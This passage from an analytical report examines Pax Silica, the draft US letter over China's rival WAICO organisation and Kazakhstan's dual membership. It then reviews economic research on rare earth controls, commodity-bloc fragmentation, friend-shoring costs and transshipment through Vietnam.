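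They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. The State Department called the result "a working partnership with a common baseline". Fewer than half of the 25 signatories had accepted that baseline on the day, and the Netherlands, home of the most important toolmaker, was not yet among them. Each government still decides which technologies it controls. The grouping has therefore moved a little closer to CoCom's lists, but it has not adopted a procedure like CoCom's for deciding on sales.

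A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica. The request appears in an explanatory statement, which is not itself a law.

### The draft letter and China's rival organisation

In January 2026 Helberg said he did not want a "purity test" for members' dealings with China. According to Wong and colleagues, he told an audience at the Hudson Institute in Washington that a country that applied one would soon have no friends left. By August his department had drafted something close to such a test.

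The change came after the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was launched in Shanghai that July with 29 founding members. China presents it as a champion of developing countries and promotes its companies' open-weight models. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such an organisation in July 2025, five months before the first Pax Silica summit, although Voronoi describes WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

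On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including the Pax Silica members. The statement is a separate and looser text from the June summit. The draft letter rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", but does not mention China. Its most quoted line is "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

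Kazakhstan was the only country that Reuters knew to have joined both organisations. Voronoi says "a handful" have joined both but does not list them. The Kazakh embassy did not reply to Reuters. China's embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Global Times), Qi and Yin (2026) quoted Chinese observers who called the plan coercive and likely to split global supply chains.

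It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. Reuters saw an undated draft that officials could still change. In late October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, still described Kazakhstan as a member of both. It says Kazakhstan joined because it needs American and Chinese technology and wants a say in the rules. The State Department's summary of the San Francisco Declaration mentions no condition about WAICO.

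Kazakhstan would lose little at present if it were expelled. Reuters reports that members get access to shared investment opportunities, but few of these exist yet. Countries can also get American chips without joining Pax Silica. Voronoi places Indonesia in WAICO, and a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027. Washington wants Kazakhstan's minerals, and by expelling the country it would lose a potential supplier that China already courts.

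The threat would be stronger if the United States made chip exports depend on membership, but that would also hurt Nvidia's sales and push undecided countries towards Huawei. Malaysia already wants to be free to buy Huawei's processors.

### How members and critics see it

The State Department calls Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted by LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies*. The declaration can be read that way, since a country can sign it and keep trading with China. The August draft is hard to reconcile with that description, because Reuters reports that Washington hopes to starve China of resources for advanced AI by making countries choose, which amounts to denial.

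China's objections are partly economic. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, predicts that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose members' companies a market. The last prediction has some support, since American suppliers lost revenue when Washington barred sales to Chinese customers. China's appeal to openness is weaker because it restricts mineral exports itself and, Reuters reports, is considering limits on foreign access to its leading AI models.

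Members with large interests on both the American and Chinese sides choose their words carefully. Omran Sharaf, a UAE assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". India signed although American officials worry about its growing dependence on Chinese technology. Singapore and the Philippines are the only members from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar quoted in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), says that China and the United States now pressure the region more openly, though the pressure itself is not new.

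Wong and colleagues advise Southeast Asian governments to keep working with both powers. They argue that Chinese models are cheaper and that the June order against Anthropic showed how easily Washington can withdraw access to American ones. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that governments will stake their future on Trump's policies, which may not last.

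Bean also complains that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership. Canada and Mexico are not members, even though Mexico has a large server industry. The Elcano institute thinks Europe has less bargaining power when the EU lacks a common chip policy. The EU itself signed in June, but this only partly addresses the concern, since the Netherlands still decides who may buy ASML's machines.

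The complaint from poorer countries is the strongest. In the Philippines, local people would give up land, water and power for the hub, while the promised factories still depended on contracts that foreign companies had not signed. If the hub brings packaging plants and jobs, the deal may look fair in ten years, but its opponents have to judge it before they know whether it will.

### Applying the tests

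Most of the tests need something to measure, and Pax Silica has not yet produced it.

Coverage would rise if the Philippine hub or the fund built plants, but neither has added any capacity yet. Members have agreed to no new restrictions, so any delay to China's chip industry comes from the older American, Dutch and Japanese export controls on chipmaking tools. The security working group might eventually tighten enforcement, and Pax Pass might catch some diverted chips.

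The United States has announced roughly $300 million for Pax Silica so far, a tiny fraction of what governments have committed to critical minerals. The Philippines may give up more land and water than any other member.

The published declaration contains few commitments that members could break, and Kazakhstan did not violate it by joining WAICO. The clearest departure from its spirit came when Washington briefly kept Anthropic's best models from the partners to whom it had offered full access six months earlier.

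Retaliation for joining Pax Silica is harder to judge. China has restricted exports to several signatories since they joined, but it had other quarrels with them. Its controls on Japan in January 2026 followed Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. In July, weeks after the EU signed, China barred a group of European organisations from receiving dual-use goods. The group included the arms maker Rheinmetall, which suggests a defence dispute.

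China's response to the San Francisco Declaration appears to have been mild. The ten governments signed it days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and nine days after the signing China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States. The suspension covers only American buyers, and Japan, which signed both declarations, was still under the controls that had left its manufacturers short of yttrium.

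## What economic studies find about trade split into blocs

The members of Pax Silica and FORGE still trade heavily with China, so nobody has yet observed a full split into blocs. Economists estimate the effects of one from earlier, smaller shocks and from models of world trade. Their studies cover far more goods and countries than any one grouping does, and the results depend heavily on how easily the economists assume companies can switch suppliers.

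### How companies outside China responded after 2010

After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the element. The working paper *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) examines the effect on foreign industries that use rare earths.

The researchers calculated how much of five rare earths each manufacturing industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, giving more weight to the elements that are hardest to replace. They used an AI language model to search rare earth patents for inventions that use less of these elements or do without them, and collected data on the exports of the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. They then compared the change after 2010 in industries that depend heavily on rare earths with the change in industries that don't.

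Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% in total by 2018. Equally exposed industries in China showed no such gain. High prices seem to have pushed foreign companies to invent ways around the shortage.

Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade in which China taxes its rare earth exports, and ran it with and without innovation.

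| Effect of the export tax | With innovation | Without innovation |
|---|---|---|
| China's GDP | +0.056% | About +0.15% |
| GDP of other regions | −0.013% to −0.029% | −0.041% to −0.076% |
| China's consumption | +0.030% | +0.120% |
| Europe's consumption | −0.021% | −0.076% |
| Japan's consumption | −0.012% | −0.047% |

Innovation removed about two thirds of the loss in other countries and most of China's gain. In another run, China produced 20% less and lost along with everyone else, because the price rose too little to make up for the smaller quantity it supplied. Export licences work more like the tax than the production cut, since they leave cheap material at home.

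The patent and export results show only that exposed industries did better than other industries. Both groups could still have done worse than they would have without the restrictions. The model is not independent evidence for the patent result, because Alfaro and colleagues set the strength of its innovation response to match that result.

The model's weakest assumption for judging a sudden cut-off is that rare earths are fairly easy to replace. It has only 14 industries, so broad that buyers of transport equipment can switch from electric cars to petrol ones, whereas a motor factory that runs out of magnets cannot make a similar switch. A loss of a few hundredths of a percent of GDP can therefore occur alongside stoppages like those at car plants in 2025. The five elements covered also exclude yttrium and terbium, which have been among the scarcest since then.

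The same mechanism could work against a grouping that denies goods to a third country. Chinese fabs, denied EUV scanners, have already turned to multi-patterning, though at a high cost per working chip.

### Why mineral prices move so much

Alvarez, Benatiya Andaloussi and colleagues (2023) studied for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) what would happen if two blocs stopped trading each of 48 commodities with each other. They started from 2019 production and trade and divided countries by a 2022 United Nations vote on the war in Ukraine. Countries that called on Russia to withdraw formed a US-European bloc, and all others formed a Chinese-Russian one.

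In their model, the percentage price rise equals the percentage of supply a market loses, divided by the sum of two responses to a 1% price rise: the percentage by which producers raise output and the percentage by which buyers cut purchases. The table uses their responses for wheat, and the mineral is a hypothetical example.

| Market | Producers add | Buyers cut | Supply lost | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
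| Wheat | 0.20% | 0.85% | 10% | About 10% |
| Mineral | 0.10% | 0.20% | 10% | About 33% |
| Same mineral, market half the size | 0.10% | 0.20% | 20% | About 67% |

Mineral supply and demand both respond little to price. A copper mine takes 16 years on average from exploration to opening, and manufacturers can rarely replace a metal quickly. Even after trade has adjusted, a split makes prices less stable because the same mine accident removes a larger share of a smaller market, as the last row shows.

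Production is also concentrated, with the top three producing countries accounting for about 70% of output of the average mineral, compared with 50% for energy. Countries in the US-European bloc mine roughly 80% of the copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium, but factories in the Chinese-Russian bloc use a great deal of them. In the simulation, prices of all four rise by more than 500% in the Chinese-Russian bloc. Prices of refined minerals rise by similar amounts in the US-European bloc, because China, Russia and South Africa do most of the refining.

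Despite these price changes, a ban on all commodity trade between the blocs would cut world output by only about 0.3%, partly because gains for some sellers would offset losses for buyers. The Chinese-Russian bloc would lose more than the US-European one. Low-income countries would lose 1.2% on average, and some more than 2%, mainly because they import so much of their food.

Some mineral exporters also lose. Chile and Peru are in the US-European bloc, so they would lose their Chinese copper customers, a loss worth up to 2.5% to 5% of national spending. Kazakhstan and Mongolia, in the other bloc, would sell copper to China at much higher prices. This gives Kazakhstan another reason to avoid choosing between Pax Silica and China.

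The model's weakest assumption is that the blocs trade nothing with each other. When Alvarez and colleagues let the countries that had abstained in the UN vote trade with both sides, the global loss almost disappeared and only Russia still had a large loss. The model also leaves out innovation, and demand for these minerals has grown since 2019. The newest version, *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and Commodity Markets* (2025), again finds large price changes for minerals and modest losses worldwide.

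### The price of buying only from friends

Stopping all trade between the blocs would cost far more. The IMF team estimated the commodity loss at about 15% of the loss from a complete ban, which implies that a complete ban would cost around 2% of world output.

*Economic costs of friendshoring* (Javorcik, Kitzmüller and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of countries trading mainly with others that share their values. Its model follows purchases between industries in different countries, so a more expensive Chinese part raises the price of everything that contains it. The working-paper version estimates a loss of up to 4.6% of world GDP. Javorcik and colleagues acknowledge that friend-shoring could insure countries against extreme disruptions.

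If friend-shoring cost a country 4.6% of its GDP every year, it would break even only if it prevented a loss of 46% of a year's GDP once every ten years. Few shortages could do that much damage, so the estimate is a strong argument against friend-shoring all trade. It is little help in judging whether to friend-shore magnets, which are a tiny part of trade.

The 4.6% is an upper estimate, and any such figure depends on which countries the modeller counts as friends and how high the barriers between blocs are. Alvarez and colleagues found estimates from 0.2% to 12% of world output in earlier research on various kinds of splits.

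In a 2023 book chapter on emerging Europe and its neighbours, Javorcik and colleagues found that most economies would lose in the medium run if trade split into blocs. Only countries that managed to stay non-aligned might gain, and their gains would be much smaller than the losses elsewhere. A government that expects others to form blocs therefore has some reason to stay out of them.

### Did trade leave China or take a longer route?

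Economists use the term "connector" countries for those that link rival blocs by trading with both. Between 2018 and 2023, US imports from China fell by around 20%, while imports from Mexico rose by 38% and from Vietnam by 177%, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *New crossroads*. Over the same years, China's exports to Mexico rose by 85% and to Vietnam by 64%.

These figures suggest that Chinese goods are reaching the United States through Vietnam, but Vietnamese companies may also be buying more from China to supply a growing home market. The goods that go on to the United States could be finished Chinese products relabeled as Vietnamese, or products made in Vietnam with Chinese parts.

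Zou and Gong (2026), in *Just passing through?*, tried to separate the two. They followed 1,360 firms in Vietnam that already exported to the United States in 2017, using shipment and domestic sales records for 2018 and 2019. They compared firms whose products competed with heavily taxed Chinese goods to firms whose products did not.

Transshipment rose in response to the first American tariffs. By the third quarter of 2018, the more exposed firms had raised their imports of finished Chinese goods by 29% relative to the others, and their exports of the same types of product to the United States by 35%. Processing increased only after May 2019, when Washington raised its main tariff from 10% to 25%, which made the tariffs look permanent. By the third quarter of 2019, these firms were importing 66% more Chinese materials and parts for processing, and exporting 98% more of the matching finished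 goods. Processing rose for consumer goods, but Zou and Gong found no significant rise for capital goods, such as machinery.

The more exposed firms also bought 48% more from suppliers inside Vietnam, but more than half of that increase was Chinese content the suppliers had imported. Zou and Gong conclude that the move to Vietnam extended China's supply chain instead of displacing it. Their data cover only two years and firms responsible for 27% of Vietnam's exports to the United States. The data exclude later entrants, which could be pure traders or new factories.

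Schulze and Xin (2025), in the IMF working paper *Demystifying Trade Patterns In A Fragmenting World*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Vietnam over a longer period. Using tables that split the value of exports by the country that added it, they compared Vietnam with a "synthetic" Vietnam, a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate what would have happened without the trade tensions. By 2022, Vietnam's own share of the value of its exports to the United States was 10 percentage points above that estimate for electrical goods and machinery, and 12 points above it for petroleum, chemicals and non-metallic minerals. China's share had fallen. The evidence for India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand was unclear.

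The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Zou and Gong found transshipment first and processing later, and Schulze and Xin's data extend three years further. But the IMF tables use only 26 broad sectors, which can hide the rerouting of individual products. Work done in a Chinese-owned factory in Vietnam also counts as Vietnamese in these tables, and Chinese companies started more new projects in Vietnam after 2018.

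For supply security, the share of value matters less than whether the factory can run without Chinese inputs. A Vietnamese plant might raise its local share from 30% to 40% and still stop when one Chinese part fails to arrive. Honda's Mexican plant stopped when it couldn't get Nexperia's chips.

There is less evidence on Mexico. Its share of US imports rose by about two percentage points between 2017 and 2023, as did Vietnam's, according to the economist Davin Chor, quoted in Asia Sentinel's *US 'Decouple' From China isn't Working*. Data storage devices and calculating machines were among the goods that gained most. Some longer routes through Mexico begin outside China, since the parts for Mexico's AI servers come largely from Taiwan.

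### How self-protection can leave everyone worse off

Governments may also spend too much on protecting themselves. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that can demand concessions by threatening to withhold something others need. The country's power over a customer is the difference between what the customer earns with that supply and what it would earn without it. Large-scale production widens this difference because it lowers the dominant supplier's costs and leaves everyone else's plants too small to compete.

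A simplified, invented case shows the problem. Countries A and B each need 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year. The dominant supplier charges $50 a kilogram if they buy 2,000 tonnes in total, $60 if they buy 1,500 and $70 if they buy 1,000. A country that buys all its magnets from this supplier also has to make political concessions worth $22 million a year, which it can avoid by making half its magnets at home for $80 a kilogram. The table shows each country's yearly cost.

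| | B relies on the supplier | B makes half at home |
|---|---|---|
| **A relies on the supplier** | A $72 million, B $72 million | A $82 million, B $70 million |
| **A makes half at home** | A $70 million, B $82 million | A $75 million, B $75 million |

A and B each pay less by building plants, whatever the other does. So both build, and each pays $75 million instead of $72 million. Neither government counts the higher price that its withdrawal imposes on the other.

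The countries could avoid this outcome by sharing one larger plant. If the plant made magnets for $65 a kilogram, each country would pay $67.5 million. The dominant country could also credibly cap its demands at $12 million per country. Each country would then pay less by relying on it, whatever the other did, and the dominant country would collect $12 million from each instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant country can gain from international rules for this reason.

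This is the opposite of the problem with a common price floor, where each member is tempted to do too little. Which problem arises depends on whether one country's plant helps the others. A refinery that sells to all members makes them all more secure, while one reserved for domestic factories mainly takes customers from a cheaper common source.

The theory depends on large savings from scale and on one dominant country that makes its demands after the others have chosen their policies. But the United States and China can both make threats. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power rests largely on financial services and Chinese power almost entirely on manufacturing.

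### How large a grouping must be

None of these studies calculates how large a bloc must be for exclusion to cost the excluded country more than the members. They suggest that the members' total GDP matters less than their share of the particular good and the number of countries that stay neutral.

Clayton and colleagues find that power grows disproportionately as a country or coalition approaches control of all supply. A drop from 95% to 85% matters a lot because it triples the share a buyer can find elsewhere, from 5% to 15%. For chip-making tools, the revenue shares of the ten largest companies give a rough measure of the supply left outside a coalition. If the United States acted alone, companies with 56% of that revenue could still sell to China. If the Netherlands joined, that would fall to 29%, and if Japan joined too, to under 5%, almost all of it Chinese. Three countries can therefore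 be enough if they control nearly all the supply, while 25 may be too few for a good that others also make.

The IMF's finding that the Chinese-Russian bloc loses more depends, for minerals, on mines in countries that have not joined any such bloc. The model puts Congo and Indonesia on the US-European side, but neither is listed as a FORGE member. In another version, Alvarez and colleagues moved nearly all emerging and developing economies to China's side, leaving only India, Indonesia and Latin America with the United States and Europe. The US-European bloc could then suffer the larger losses, mainly because of oil.

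If a bloc succeeds in keeping a mineral from China, its members also gain a reason to leave, because the price in China rises and any member that switches sides can sell there at that price. The IMF model shows the same incentive in reverse. South Africa, which mines a third of the world's manganese, starts on China's side. If it changed blocs, the price on that side could rise by more than 800%. A mineral bloc that depends on one or two large mining countries would have to keep paying them to stay.

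### Excluding China or diversifying with everyone

Open diversification means adding suppliers in any country, including those that also trade with China, without barring Chinese goods. Clayton and colleagues (2026) give it the strongest theoretical support, estimating that diversifying a few key inputs could provide much of the available security with little fragmentation. Schulze and Xin (2025) warn that even connector countries that gain at first will lose in the long run if trade keeps splitting. Alvarez and colleagues (2023) call for at least a "green corridor" agreement that keeps critical minerals moving between blocs.

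Diversification may also deter restrictions. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank paper by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, models a partial Chinese export ban. SUERF's *Rare earths hard choices*, a 2026 summary of the work, explains that a partial ban is compatible with China's incentive to avoid setting off large-scale diversification. If that is right, new suppliers have some value before anyone needs them, because a believable plan to build more gives Beijing a reason for restraint.

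Zou and Gong's 2026 results are the best recent evidence for stricter exclusion. If factories in a friendly country buy their materials from China, open diversification changes the seller but may not make the buyer safer. Members could respond with rules on the origin of parts, but customs officers would have to trace several layers of suppliers. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that trading away American technology controls for rare earths would give China more reason to escalate later. But a country can refuse such concessions and still buy from anyone, so this argument doesn't support exclusion.

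Low prices are the harder problem for open diversification, because Chinese metal can bankrupt the new plants if it stays on sale. Subsidies and price floors can prevent this without excluding China, and they cost much less than the 2% or more of output that models predict would be lost in a full split. Denial, by contrast, cannot work while the restricted good remains on open sale.

A small amount of new capacity outside China also protects better against a cutoff of one country than against a cutoff of many. Suppose the world refines 1,000 tonnes of a metal and China controls 85%, leaving 150 tonnes elsewhere. If China cuts off one country that uses 50 tonnes, that country can buy all it needs from other refiners, though at a higher price. If China cuts off every foreign buyer and they need 300 tonnes in total, half of their demand goes unmet. The first 10% of diversification is therefore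 worth most against selective pressure, such as China's controls on Japan in 2026. Even then, the new capacity must supply the element the country needs, as Japan found with dysprosium.
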